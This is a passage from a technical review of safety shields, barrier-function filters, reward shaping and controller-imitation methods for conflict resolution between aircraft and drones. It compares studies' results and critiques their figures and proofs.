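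With 32 aircraft, the shield has a clear benefit. Its mean is 7.35 lower than the baseline's, about three times the standard error of the difference. Shaping's mean is 1.13 lower than the shield's, but that is less than one standard error, so the order of the two could be due to chance.

Taye and colleagues state that the shield reduced NMACs by up to 78.71 percent, but the means in their table imply 74 percent. A 78.71 percent reduction would require a mean of 2.12, which is exactly 53 NMACs in 25 runs. The mean in the table, 2.61, cannot be the average of 25 whole numbers, so the mistake may be in the table.

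The gain from shaping is harder to explain. The added term is κ*V(s′)* − *V(s)*, as in the shaping theorem, where κ is the discount, but here the potential *V* is the score that the planner already uses. Adding the term to the score of each next state gives (1 + κ)*V(s′)* − *V(s)*, which ranks the actions exactly as *V(s′)* does, so the planner would make the same choices. The reduction with 32 aircraft is too large to be chance, so the program must apply the term in a way that the paper doesn't describe, and anyone copying the method would need the code.

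### Deadlock and emergency maneuvers

The shield removes any action that leads to a state with a negative score. Taye and colleagues treat a negative score as equivalent to being inside an intruder's reachable set, but the two can differ near a destination. If distances are in meters, an aircraft gets about 121 points for being 500 meters from its vertiport and loses at most 48 points over a five-second horizon for being 100 meters from the source of a penalty. The total is positive, so the shield would allow the action. In the middle of the test area, 15 km from any vertiport, the destination term is close to zero and this problem does not arise.

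When every action leads to a negative score, the shield removes all of them. The planner then switches briefly to an emergency set of actions, with flight-path and roll angles of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 degrees in either direction. Even the mildest of these combines a 30-degree bank with a 30-degree climb or dive, although the normal limit for both is about 20 degrees.

At 50 meters per second, a 30-degree climb gains about 4,900 feet per minute and a 70-degree climb about 9,200. In a level turn with 70 degrees of bank, the wings must carry 2.9 times the aircraft's weight, compared with 1.06 times at 20 degrees. The simplified flight model does not account for engine power or structural load, so the simulated aircraft can follow commands that a real air taxi probably could not. The safeguard itself produces these maneuvers, which are abnormal by any ordinary standard. Taye and colleagues acknowledge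 that the maneuvers are aggressive and sacrifice comfort.

The paper reports an average of 0.01 deadlocks with 16 aircraft and 0.13 with 32. Averages over 25 runs would be multiples of 0.04, so these must have been calculated another way. If they are averages per aircraft, there were about four deadlocks across all the 16-aircraft runs and about a hundred across the 32-aircraft runs, or about four in each 32-aircraft run. Four deadlocks can hardly account for 35 NMACs, so most of the NMACs with 16 aircraft probably happened while the shield still had actions available. Errors in the estimated reachable sets may be one reason.

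Emergency commands can also endanger other aircraft. Each aircraft estimates an intruder's reachable set by sampling from the normal actions. An intruder that banks at 70 degrees can leave the set its neighbors have just computed, so an action that passed their safety check may no longer be safe.

### Does a safe action always exist?

Taye and colleagues present a theorem that if an aircraft using their planner knows the terrain and nearby intruders' dynamics and current states, it can choose an action guaranteed to keep it out of every unsafe set and bring it to its destination.

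The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the aircraft has entered an unsafe set or stopped making progress. According to the proof, the aircraft has the locations of the unsafe sets, so it can choose an action that avoids them, and the reward always draws it toward the destination, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof assumes that a safe action exists, but this needs to be proved, because knowing where the unsafe sets are doesn't guarantee a way around them. A deadlock is a counterexample, since every normal action from it leads into an unsafe set.

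This can happen because of the aircraft's limits. The paper plots reachable sets over five seconds. In that time, a 20-degree bank moves an aircraft only about 45 meters sideways, less than a third of the horizontal NMAC distance. A 20-degree climb at 50 meters per second gains about 85 meters, which is enough to pass over one intruder but not if another is above it. The aircraft also can't stop and wait, because its minimum speed is 25 meters per second.

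The claim about progress has a similar gap, because an aircraft can circle indefinitely if the way to its destination stays blocked, even though the reward favors getting closer. A valid theorem would need the conditions that Wang and colleagues describe. The aircraft would have to start in a set of states where a safe action is always available, and someone would have to prove that such a set exists for 32 aircraft.

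### When several aircraft meet

A deadlock can have two causes, which *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) calls single-constraint failure and constraint conflict. In a single-constraint failure, no available input satisfies one particular constraint, as when an aircraft starts to brake too late. In a constraint conflict, the aircraft could satisfy each constraint alone but not all of them together. For example, one intruder may require a right turn of at least 5 degrees while another requires a left turn of at least 5 degrees.

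*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) measures how often safety filters have no solution, meaning that no action satisfies all their constraints, in simulations of 6 to 12 small vehicles crossing a square about 5 meters wide. Each pair of vehicles shared responsibility for avoiding each other. With equal shares, filters had no solution in 27 percent of control steps with six identical vehicles and in 69 percent with twelve. When a central program set the shares to give the worst-placed vehicle as much room as possible, these rates fell to 5 and 7 percent. In fleets of vehicles with different capabilities, runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160.

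Sah and Keshavan also tested which constraint to relax when no solution satisfied all of them. Relaxing the one for the closest pair restored a solution in only 4 to 6 percent of 52 cases, while relaxing the one their method identified did so in 94 percent. The nearest intruder is therefore often not the one preventing a solution.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with three air taxis. Each pair is in its own safe set, so any two could avoid each other. But when all three meet, they lose separation even though all are trying to avoid it. Such a state, called a "leaky corner", lies in the overlap of the pairwise safe sets but outside the safe set for the whole group.

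Computing the true safe set is impractical for three or more aircraft. The air taxis fly at a single altitude, and five variables describe the relative state of a pair. A grid with 50 points per variable has about 300 million points, and the pairwise calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Three aircraft need nine variables, which would multiply the number of points by more than six million.

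### Training aircraft to stay out of leaky corners

Choi and colleagues use three layers. A learned policy proposes an action, a second module finds the neighbor with the smallest barrier value *B*, and a filter corrects the action for that pair only. Both aircraft in the pair solve the same problem:

minimize ‖*aᵢ* − *aᵢ*(policy)‖² + ‖*aⱼ* − *aⱼ*(policy)‖², subject to *dB/dt* + γ*B* ≥ 0

Each aircraft then flies its own part of the solution. Handling one pair at a time avoids constraint conflicts inside the filter, but it leaves the other neighbors unprotected. Sah and Keshavan's results suggest that the most urgent pair is not always the most important. However, they relaxed only one constraint, while this filter drops all but one.

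The policy therefore has to learn to avoid such situations. Choi and colleagues define a conflict range, the distance beyond which one aircraft can stay safe whatever the other does. It is 4,600 feet for a separation minimum of 2,200 feet. They prove that if an aircraft is in the safe set of every pair it belongs to, and at most one other aircraft is within its conflict range, there are actions that keep it separated from all the others. The close pair cooperates, and the more distant aircraft can stay away on their own. The proof covers only conflicts involving that aircraft, so the others may still come into conflict with each other.

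Training includes a penalty when two or more other aircraft are within the conflict range. For each one at distance *d* and approaching, the penalty is:

(conflict range − *d*) × *d* × closing speed

The second factor comes from the dot product of relative position and relative velocity in the printed formula. At a given closing speed, the penalty is largest at half the conflict range, which is 2,300 feet in the example, just outside the separation minimum. A single close aircraft brings no penalty, because the filter can handle it.

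Choi and colleagues use no filter or penalty for the first half of training, so that the policy can learn to navigate. They then switch on the filter and gradually raise its separation distance from zero, which they call a curriculum.

### Air taxis merging and crossing

Choi and colleagues trained nine variants but tested only three on air taxis. One was trained without a filter or penalty, one with the filter and curriculum, and one with the filter, curriculum and conflict penalty. The air taxis fly at 60 to 175 knots and turn by at most about 6 degrees per second. The separation minimum was 1,500 feet, three times the NMAC distance, and each test had 25 runs.

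In the merging test, eight routes in the San Francisco Bay Area join a single corridor, with one aircraft on each route. In the crossing test, 16 aircraft fly along two intersecting corridors. The table gives the mean travel time, the share of recorded time below the separation minimum, and the share of recorded time with several aircraft inside the conflict range ("crowding").

| Training | Merging: time / below minimum / crowding | Crossing: time / below minimum / crowding |
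|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s / 0.055% / 2.4% | 987 s / 0.058% / 2.1% |
| Filter and curriculum | 618 s / 0.042% / 5.5% | 781 s / 0.129% / 3.8% |
| Filter, curriculum and conflict penalty | 451 s / 0.021% / 3.2% | 661 s / 0.056% / 1.6% |

The clearest result is travel time, which the full method cut by a third in both tests. The safety result is weaker. At the crossing, the full method spent almost the same share of time below the minimum as the policy trained without any safety measures. Because a longer flight lowers this share for the same time below the minimum, it helps to multiply by travel time, which gives about 0.37 seconds per flight for the full method and 0.57 for the other policy. But these are small amounts from 25 runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied.

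Training with the filter but without the penalty more than doubled the share of time below the minimum at the crossing. This may be because the policy learns to rely on the filter, which protects it from one neighbor at a time. Adding the penalty to the filter and curriculum reduced crowding by 42 percent in the merging test and 58 percent at the crossing.

All nine variants were tested on simulated quadrotors, small drones that can stop in the air. Each entry below gives the mean travel time in seconds and the crowding rate over 100 runs.

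| Training | Three drones | Four drones | Six drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No filter, no penalty | 19.1 / 16.2% | 18.3 / 8.7% | 29.2 / 21.9% |
| 2. No filter, penalty for lost separation | 18.9 / 16.0% | 18.2 / 7.1% | 29.8 / 19.7% |
| 3. No filter, conflict penalty | 18.4 / 14.9% | 17.7 / 6.6% | 28.6 / 19.7% |
| 4. Filter, no curriculum | 18.8 / 13.4% | 18.7 / 7.2% | 29.1 / 17.1% |
| 5. Filter and curriculum | 16.1 / 11.8% | 17.6 / 5.3% | 28.5 / 16.9% |
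| 6. As 5, penalty for lost separation | 17.7 / 15.0% | 18.3 / 5.9% | 28.9 / 17.0% |
| 7. As 5, penalty for leaving the safe set | 17.6 / 11.2% | 17.9 / 5.3% | 29.0 / 15.8% |
| 8. As 5, penalty when the filter intervenes | 18.4 / 8.6% | 20.5 / 2.7% | 31.3 / 6.9% |
| 9. As 5, conflict penalty (full method) | 16.9 / 10.8% | 17.8 / 5.4% | 28.6 / 15.1% |

All nine variants flew these tests with the filter on, and none lost separation except in runs that started with drones already too close together. The filter was enough to separate aircraft that can stop, and training mainly affected efficiency. The conflict penalty made little difference here. Variant 5, which lacks it, was slightly faster than the full method in all three tests.

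Variant 8 had by far the least crowding, but its drones reached fewer of their waypoints, averaging 1.7 out of 3 in the six-drone test compared with 2.4 for the full method. Penalizing every filter intervention trains a policy to keep drones away from other aircraft even when that means not completing their routes.

A filter's safety also depends on how the designer obtains the barrier function. Choi and colleagues compared their method with a filter that used a standard formula for the barrier instead of a computed value function. With four drones, there were no losses of separation under either method. When eight drones changed places between two lines, they were below the minimum separation for 8.8 percent of the recorded time with the standard filter and for none of it with Choi and colleagues' method.

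### Choosing a filter, shaping or both

A filter with a computed pairwise safe set is the natural choice when most encounters involve two aircraft, their positions are reliable, and they can stop or turn tightly. Unlike a reward, it can guarantee separation for a pair, but adding it only after training can make flights less efficient. In a test with three real quadrotors, a policy trained without the filter took 25 seconds to finish, compared with 13 for the full method, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint and the drone had to come around again. This was a single comparison, but training with the filter on also gave better results in simulation.

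A filter can also fail to help a policy that already avoids conflicts well. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a trained speed-control policy for delivery drones with satellite position errors of up to 60 meters. They ran each setting 100 times with about 65 drones per run, and counted a pass within 100 meters as an NMAC. One filter corrected the policy's actions, and the other corrected its inputs by giving it the most dangerous traffic positions consistent with the possible error.

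Filtering actions made no measurable difference to near mid-air collisions (NMACs), but filtering inputs reduced them from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged over all error levels. When positions were accurate, however, input filtering raised them from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. This increase, from two NMACs to eight, could be chance, but a designer should check for it.

The action filter almost always found a permitted action, so deadlock does not explain why it failed. Zongo and Wei attribute the failure to the filter checking only one second ahead and disrupting sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned. The filter's test was also weak once the margin was negative. It required the next margin to be at least 0.8 times the current one, so a move from −1,000 to −800 would pass even though the aircraft was still in danger. If poor position data are the main risk, correcting the inputs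 is a better first step than filtering actions.

Shaping or a conflict penalty makes more sense where three or more aircraft often meet and none can stop, because pairwise filters give no guarantee there, but neither alternative guarantees separation. Taye and colleagues' shaped planner still had 37 NMACs in its 25 runs with 32 aircraft. They did not test shaping and the shield together, so there is no evidence on whether combining them would work better than using either alone.

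For air taxis in busy corridors, the layered study supports combining training that keeps aircraft from bunching up with a filter for the pairs that still get close. The filter should be the last step before the aircraft flies the action. Pang and colleagues' training procedure instead added random noise after the filter. The designer also has to decide what happens in a deadlock and test that fallback separately, counting how often it activates and checking whether its commands stay within the aircraft's normal limits. If it activates often, the remedy is to have the aircraft start avoiding each other earlier or to put fewer of them in the same airspace, not to enlarge the emergency set.

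## Keeping maneuvers to those pilots and controllers would accept

No passenger aircraft should bank at 70 degrees, even if doing so lets a shield get an air taxi out of a deadlock and keep it separated from other aircraft. Most abnormal maneuvers are harder to recognize, and the field has no standard threshold for them. But a designer can measure the bank and climb angles, the size of each turn or level change, the number of instructions per flight, how often one instruction reverses another, the extra distance or time, and how much the maneuver differs from what a controller would do.

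### What the studies measure

Badea et al. and Nilsson et al. both let an aircraft turn by up to 22.5 degrees in a five-second step, and their simulators complete the turn instantly. A jet at 450 knots with 25 degrees of bank turns at about 1.1 degrees per second, so a 22.5-degree turn would take about 20 seconds. Completing it in five seconds would require about 62 degrees of bank. These simulators don't model bank, so the results can't show whether an aircraft could fly the commands.

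The simulators used in *Conflict Resolution Strategy Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Sui, Ma and Dong, 2023) and *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) limit how fast an aircraft can turn or climb. Neither paper reports the angles.

| Measure | Badea and colleagues | Nilsson and colleagues | Sui and colleagues | Carvell and colleagues |
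|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and climb angle | No | No | No | No |
| Size of maneuver | Averages only | No | Yes | Examples only |
| Number of instructions | No | Per aircraft | No | Per run |
| Reversals | No | No | No | Described, not counted |
| Extra distance or time | Time | Distance | No | No |
| Comparison with controllers | No | No | Claimed, without data | No |

Extra distance is a poor substitute for the missing measures. Nilsson and colleagues' unrestricted policies turned each aircraft nearly 100 times but added little distance, because small turns in opposite directions cancel out. Counting reversals in turn direction would reveal these turns. The count should include only reversals made before the two aircraft pass each other, because every avoidance maneuver eventually needs a turn back to the route.

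### Speed-only advisories

The most restrictive approach lets a policy change only speed, as in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, D2MAV-A, and Aziz and Wei's work. A speed change involves no bank, climb or detour, and a controller can issue it in a few words. Speed changes work best when one aircraft is overtaking another. If the aircraft behind is 30 knots faster, slowing it by 30 knots stops the gap from closing.

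Speed changes alone can't resolve head-on conflicts. In one of Sui and colleagues' test sets, 50 of the 100 conflicts involved aircraft flying in opposite directions. Carvell and colleagues also object that speed-only studies keep all aircraft at one level. This leaves out the climbs and descents that controllers use to separate traffic and to hand it to the next sector at an agreed altitude.

However, allowing more kinds of maneuver doesn't always help. When Badea and colleagues added a second altitude to heading and speed control, average losses of separation with 10 aircraft rose from 0.52 to 0.88 per episode. They suggest that so few aircraft produce too few conflicts that need a climb. The reward may also be responsible, since it subtracts 9 for an aircraft at the second altitude and 10 for a loss of separation. If both penalties apply at every step, an aircraft loses more reward by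 spending 30 seconds at the second altitude than by losing separation for 25 seconds.

### A short list of familiar commands

Sui and colleagues limit the policy to commands that controllers already use. For either aircraft in a conflict, it can order:

- a climb or descent of 300 to 1,500 meters, in steps of 300
- a speed change of 10, 20 or 30 knots
- a route offset of 6 nautical miles to either side
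- a direct flight to the next waypoint

The policy starts five minutes before the predicted loss of separation and can issue one command a minute. The study defines a "conflict" as the loss of separation itself, when aircraft are less than 10 km apart horizontally and less than 300 meters apart vertically.

After 20,000 training steps, the policy resolved all 1,000 test conflicts. The average reward was 1.387, and a single 300-meter level change that works in the first minute earns 1.40, so most conflicts probably needed only one command. Because the list of maneuvers is so short, the policy is less precise, and an aircraft that needs only a 3-mile offset still has to fly a 6-mile one.

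In the separate set of 100 conflicts, the policy used altitude 57 times, heading 27 times and speed 16 times. Sui and colleagues consider this consistent with controllers' habits but present no data from controllers. The reward also gives altitude changes the most points. Before scaling, a 300-meter level change earns 40 points, a 10-knot speed change 30 and an offset 25.

Another term penalizes differences between successive commands of the same type. It appears to compare only their sizes, in which case it would not penalize a 300-meter climb followed by a 300-meter descent. To discourage such reversals, the term would also have to compare direction.

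### Charging for instructions or rationing them

A policy that can choose any turn angle doesn't need a long list of commands, but it can issue many small corrections. In Nilsson and colleagues' tests, aircraft still made about 20 turns each despite a fixed penalty per turn. Lengthening each step from 5 to 20 seconds reduced this to between 7 and 16, but aircraft also lost separation more often and flew further, probably because the policy had to wait longer to correct a mistake.

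Their priority filter worked better, cutting turns to about two per aircraft. Each aircraft's policy outputs a turn and a priority between −1 and 1. The filter executes only the turn with the highest priority, or no turn if every priority is below zero. A small penalty on positive priorities discourages unnecessary requests. The filtered policies had slightly more losses of separation than the unrestricted ones.

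The filter prevents two aircraft in a head-on conflict from turning at the same moment. At 450 knots each, they get 1.25 miles closer during the five-second wait. The radio frequency can also be busy even when each aircraft receives few instructions. Across the filtered policies that Nilsson and colleagues trained, a scenario of about 17 minutes took between 17 and 85 instructions in total. The higher figure is one every 12 seconds, which leaves pilots little time to read them back.

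### Online action-stacking

Carvell and colleagues train a policy on small turns and afterwards combine those turns into realistic instructions. A single policy, trained with PPO, directs two Boeing 757s through an artificial sector about 120 nautical miles across. At each six-second step, it has five possible actions: do nothing, or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right.

During training, a damping penalty discourages frequent instructions. Before weighting, the penalty is 1 when the policy issues an instruction, and it shrinks by 0.1 per step until it reaches zero a minute later. Each new instruction to the same aircraft resets it to 1. If an aircraft has to turn 70 degrees, seven 10-degree turns issued a minute apart incur a total penalty of 38.5, while seven issued at consecutive steps incur 11.5. The policy therefore learns to issue turns in bursts.

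After training, a separate program turns each burst into one instruction:

1. Give the policy the current state.
2. If it chooses a 10-degree turn, add this to the aircraft's assigned heading but leave its position and speed unchanged.
3. Give the policy the updated state, and repeat for as long as it chooses the same turn.
4. Stop when it chooses to do nothing or to turn the other aircraft.
5. Issue the total as a single instruction.

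Seven 10-degree right turns become "turn right 70 degrees". This works because the state describes the route relative to the assigned heading, so it reflects the turns already ordered. The combined instruction only approximates the sequence it replaces, because in training the aircraft flew on for six seconds between turns. A jet at 450 knots covers about 4.5 miles between the first and last of seven such turns.

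Carvell and colleagues compared this policy with one that could order turns of up to 90 degrees directly, which required 37 possible actions. Each row gives the average over 100 runs, and the instruction counts include both aircraft.

| Task and policy | Instructions per run | Runs with a loss of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Route only, 5 actions, no damping | 113.0 | Not an aim |
| Route only, 5 actions, damping | 14.5 | Not an aim |
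| Route only, 5 actions, damping and stacking | 7.2 | Not an aim |
| Route only, 37 actions | 6.3 | Not an aim |
| Route and avoidance, 5 actions, damping and stacking | 81.2 | 1 |
| Route and avoidance, 37 actions | 126.3 | 9 |

When the aircraft only had to follow their routes, damping removed most of the instructions and stacking halved the rest. Carvell and colleagues call the difference between 7.2 and 6.3 statistically insignificant, but it is almost two standard errors, so the larger action set may have a slight advantage here.

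With avoidance added, the smaller action set did better on both measures. The study doesn't give separation results for the five-action policy without stacking, so this comparison shows the benefit of a smaller action set, not of stacking. Each result also comes from a single trained policy.

The weakness is the 81 instructions, or one every 22 seconds in a 30-minute run with only two aircraft. That is about 41 per aircraft, although the training reward defines success as fewer than 30. The run that Carvell and colleagues illustrate, with seven instructions and a closest approach of 18 miles, is far from typical.

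The reward weights may explain the high count. The avoidance penalty applies whenever the projected paths come close. If the aircraft are 75 miles apart and on course to pass within 5 miles of each other, the weighted avoidance penalty is 0.37 per step, which exceeds the maximum damping penalty of 0.3. Frequent corrections can therefore increase the total reward.

Stacking also works for altitude. In a separate test with one aircraft and no conflicts, it merged 15 climb commands into one. Carvell and colleagues have not yet combined vertical control with conflict avoidance.

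### One kind of instruction at a time

*SARL* (structure-aligned reinforcement learning), presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, restricts what a single instruction can contain. It addresses policies that tell a pilot to turn, change speed and descend all at once, as Li and colleagues' policy can because its actions combine all three.

The method has three parts. A graph network represents the aircraft and the physical relations between them, so the number of aircraft can vary. A mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks, only some of which are active at a time, is meant to stabilize decisions. The policy issues one kind of instruction, such as a heading change, and a safety shield based on aviation rules restricts its actions and guides it toward standard instructions.

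According to *SARL*, existing policies have poor "action stability" when the number of aircraft changes, because their structure doesn't suit the way controllers issue instructions. In simulation, the new method achieved a higher success rate and better operational efficiency than other reinforcement learning methods. Neither result measures stability, and a policy that issues one clear instruction at a time can still order left, right and left again. Testing whether the mixture of experts improves stability would require counting reversals with and without it, because the shield could also cause any improvement.

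### Forbidding reversals

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a planner with an explicit rule prohibiting reversals. Mallard uses search instead of learning and is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side.

Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic and finds the earliest predicted loss of separation. It then tries standard maneuvers in an order that depends on the geometry of the conflict. It prefers speed control or a temporary change of lane for overtaking, and a change of level or lane for head-on conflicts. After each attempt, it simulates the whole sector again and resolves any new conflict in the same way, up to a depth of three. If this fails, it goes back and tries the next maneuver. It accepts the first plan that would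 keep all the aircraft separated even if they lost radio contact for 15 minutes.

The rule against reversals is called a monotonic axis constraint. Once Mallard has moved an aircraft to the right, it can increase the offset but can't move the aircraft back to the left until the conflict has passed. Altitude has its own constraint, so the aircraft can still climb or descend.

For example, aircraft A moves to the right-hand lane to pass B head-on, and the next simulation predicts a conflict with C in that lane. Moving A back would resolve the conflict with C but restore the one with B, so a search without the rule could keep switching A between the two lanes. With the rule, Mallard has to find another solution, such as a change of level. The rule can also exclude a good option. If B has since climbed out of the way, A could safely return to its original lane, but the rule may still forbid this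 until A and B have passed each other.

The same rule could filter a learned policy's actions by removing opposite turns, although this would make deadlock more likely. The evidence for Mallard is still limited. Controllers found its reasoning familiar in walkthroughs, and it resolved conflicts in a few simple scenarios, but Kent and colleagues give no success rates.

### Learning from controllers' own choices

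Guleria, Tran and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore recorded how two controllers resolved the same simulated conflicts using only turns (*A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*). After filtering, they had 612 resolutions from controller A and 571 from controller B.

Controller A turned whichever aircraft was further from the crossing in 432 cases, while Controller B more often turned the nearer one. On average, Controller A acted 6.6 minutes before the loss of separation and moved the aircraft 11 nautical miles off its route. Controller B acted 8.7 minutes before and moved it 16 nautical miles.

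Guleria and colleagues trained a chain of five models for each controller. The models predict which aircraft to turn, when to start the turn, the heading, the sideways deviation and the waypoint where the aircraft rejoins its route. Each model also uses the earlier models' predictions as input.

| Prediction | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct aircraft | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Average error in starting point | 0.38 nautical miles | 0.52 nautical miles |
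| Average error in heading | 5.15° | 3.66° |
| Average error in sideways deviation | 1.18 nautical miles | 1.63 nautical miles |
| Correct waypoint | 93.6% | 99.2% |

The models do much better than always choosing the further aircraft, which would be right 71 percent of the time for controller A, or always choosing the nearer one, which would be right 57 percent of the time for controller B. However, the published list of inputs includes the initial heading of the aircraft that the controller turned and its distance from the crossing when the turn began. If the models received these inputs as listed, the inputs already contained part of the answer.

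The tests also used the same five crossings as the training data, so they don't show how the models would handle a new crossing. The accuracy figures measure how similar the predicted maneuver is to a controller's, not whether the predicted maneuver would keep the aircraft apart.

*Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning* (Guleria, 2024) extended the work to eight controllers and modeled them both individually and in groups. With up to 7.5 percent noise added to the data, the models chose the correct aircraft more than 92.7 percent of the time. Average errors were below 5.3 nautical miles for the starting point and 5.3 degrees for the heading. In a later experiment, professional controllers selected solutions that matched their own strategy in over 70 percent of scenarios. This suggests that familiarity helps acceptance, though controllers preferred a different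 solution in the remaining scenarios.

Training by imitation alone doesn't reward a policy for outperforming the people it imitates, and it provides no examples of situations they never faced. Sui and colleagues describe a compromise from an earlier study, which used reinforcement learning but included in the reward how closely the policy's solution matched a controller's.

### Safe maneuvers that look unfamiliar

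Requiring a policy to act like a controller can exclude safe but unfamiliar solutions. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that Mallard can't produce maneuver types outside its library. Imitation can also preserve inefficient habits. The two Nanyang controllers kept aircraft well over the required 5 miles apart, averaging 8.5 miles for A and 8.8 for B, but B's aircraft strayed about 5 miles further from their routes. A policy that used smaller detours than either controller would score worse on similarity while leaving more airspace free for others.

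Which maneuvers are acceptable also depends on who carries out the instructions. Nilsson and colleagues note that many small adjustments may not be a problem for drones, or in airspace where aircraft separate themselves, because no controller has to communicate them.

Explaining an unfamiliar maneuver is an alternative to forbidding it. Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Automating the Resolution of Flight*, identify solution quality and transparent decisions as two major factors in whether controllers will hand over control. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, tested explanations of learned policies with 26 people from industry and research. Participants' understanding improved by 19 to 61 percent, depending on the task, but their trust rose by only 0.22 on a five-point scale.

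But some conventions exist for safety. Kent and colleagues point out that an aircraft in a standard lane stays on a known route if its radio fails, while one on an open-ended heading could leave the sector or enter another conflict. Controllers may also have to take over partway through a maneuver, which is harder if they don't recognize the plan. Sui and colleagues warn that controllers become less aware of the traffic, and less likely to intervene, as automation gets more reliable.

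It therefore makes sense to treat aircraft performance limits, the number of instructions a frequency can carry, and safety after a radio failure as fixed requirements. Matching a particular controller's choices is better treated as a preference, since even the two controllers at Nanyang often disagreed about which aircraft to turn.

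## Traffic denser than or different from the training traffic

A policy limited to familiar commands can still choose the wrong one when traffic differs from its training traffic. D2MAV-A averaged at least 29.99 successful aircraft out of 30 in each of its original sectors. When Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of agent in one of those sectors and tested it in another, an average of 5.4 aircraft out of 30 lost separation.

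### Why a policy fails in another sector

New routes can change what the inputs mean. D2MAV-A's inputs include each aircraft's location and its distance from the intersection. In a sector with one intersection, a policy may learn that an aircraft past it is no longer a threat, which is wrong in a sector with a second intersection further on. Geometry alone can cause failures, even in lighter traffic. In one of Guo and colleagues' test sectors, an average of 3.8 out of 30 aircraft lost separation with arrivals 6 to 10 minutes apart, compared with 3 to 6 minutes in training.

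Denser traffic makes knock-on conflicts more likely. A policy trained in light traffic encounters few of them during training, and it may learn to resolve conflicts in ways that need empty airspace.

Position and speed errors make the policy respond to an encounter that differs from the actual one. Speed errors matter more the further ahead a program predicts. An error of 1 meter per second shifts an intruder's predicted position by 60 meters after a minute, more than the 50-meter separation standard in some drone studies. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) models how such errors affect conflict detection and, in turn, the avoidance maneuver.

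A shared policy may learn a convention, such as always slowing the aircraft further from a crossing. This convention can fail when other aircraft follow different rules. If the other aircraft's software has the opposite convention, both aircraft may slow down or both may hold their speed.

### Voting over disturbed copies

Guo and colleagues' remedy is DODA (dropout and data augmentation), a module that works with a trained policy and needs no further training. At each 12-second decision, it goes through four steps:

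1. Scale the observation to values between 0 and 1, and make five copies, adding random noise of up to 0.1 either way to each value.
2. Run each copy through the network five times, switching off a random 20 percent or so of the units in two layers each time. This is called dropout.
3. For each copy, draw one action at random from the five results.
4. Fly the action that wins the vote among the five copies.

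The noise represents errors in the observation, and the dropout represents uncertainty in the network. If three copies produce "slow down", one produces "hold" and one produces "speed up", the aircraft slows down.

As published, the procedure draws one of five independent results at random, which gives the same probabilities as running the network once. Four of every five passes therefore have no effect on the vote.

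Guo and colleagues trained the agent in sector A, the simplest, with a flat penalty in its reward for losing separation. They then ran 50 simulations per setting in sectors B, C and D without retraining it. The table gives the average number of aircraft, out of 30, that lost separation.

| Traffic and method | Sector B | Sector C | Sector D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training density, no module | 5.40 | 4.31 | 6.52 |
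| Training density, noise and vote only | 1.40 | 0.07 | 4.60 |
| Training density, dropout only | 2.79 | 0.00 | 3.80 |
| Training density, full DODA | 2.40 | 0.19 | 4.95 |
| Heavy traffic, no module | 7.40 | 11.20 | 9.13 |
| Heavy traffic, full DODA | 3.60 | 0.80 | 5.60 |

DODA reduced failures in every sector, by 96 percent in C but only 24 percent in D. The full module never beat the better of its two parts, and in C and D it did worse than either part alone. Guo and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so these smaller differences may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that combining the parts helps.

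The gain from dropout alone is surprising because that version has no vote. It draws one action from five passes, which amounts to flying the policy with dropout left on, so averaging out errors can't explain the gain. The gain may occur because random choices keep aircraft with the same policy from all slowing down together, but the study did not test this.

In heavy traffic, aircraft arrived every 2.6 to 3 minutes, about 1.6 times the training rate. Failures increased in all three sectors even with DODA, but stayed well below the level without it. In sector D, almost one aircraft in five still lost separation.

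### Errors that all the copies share

A vote helps when each copy usually gives the right answer and the copies make different mistakes. Suppose only two actions are plausible and each copy independently has a 20 percent chance of choosing the wrong one. The majority of five will then be wrong about 6 percent of the time. If each copy is instead wrong 60 percent of the time, the vote raises the error rate to about 68 percent.

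DODA's copies are also far from independent, because they all describe the same encounter and pass through the same trained network. If the network never learned in training to slow down for traffic at a second crossing, adding a little noise or dropping a few units will not make it do so. The copies also share the error in a false position report, because all five are scattered around the false position.

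A shared error can produce a unanimous vote, so agreement among the copies is a poor sign of safety. The many remaining failures in sector D are consistent with shared errors, although the study did not record how the votes split. The dissertation *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance* includes DODA and combines it with a deliberate search for failures.

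### Limiting demand before departure

Another option is to keep traffic density within what the policy can handle. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (Chen, Evans and colleagues, 2024) does this by holding aircraft on the ground. The method divides time at each crossing or merging point into 200-second windows and caps the number of aircraft in each. A flight that would arrive in a full window departs later, and an optimizer chooses departure times that minimize the total delay.

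Each simulation run had 30 air taxis on three routes, all at one altitude, with two bottlenecks. The policy, a version of D2MAV-A, could change speed every four seconds and considered only the aircraft ahead, which simplifies merging. Because only the aircraft behind reacts, it has to slow down, whereas if two aircraft each treated the other as an intruder, either could slow down and both might make the same choice.

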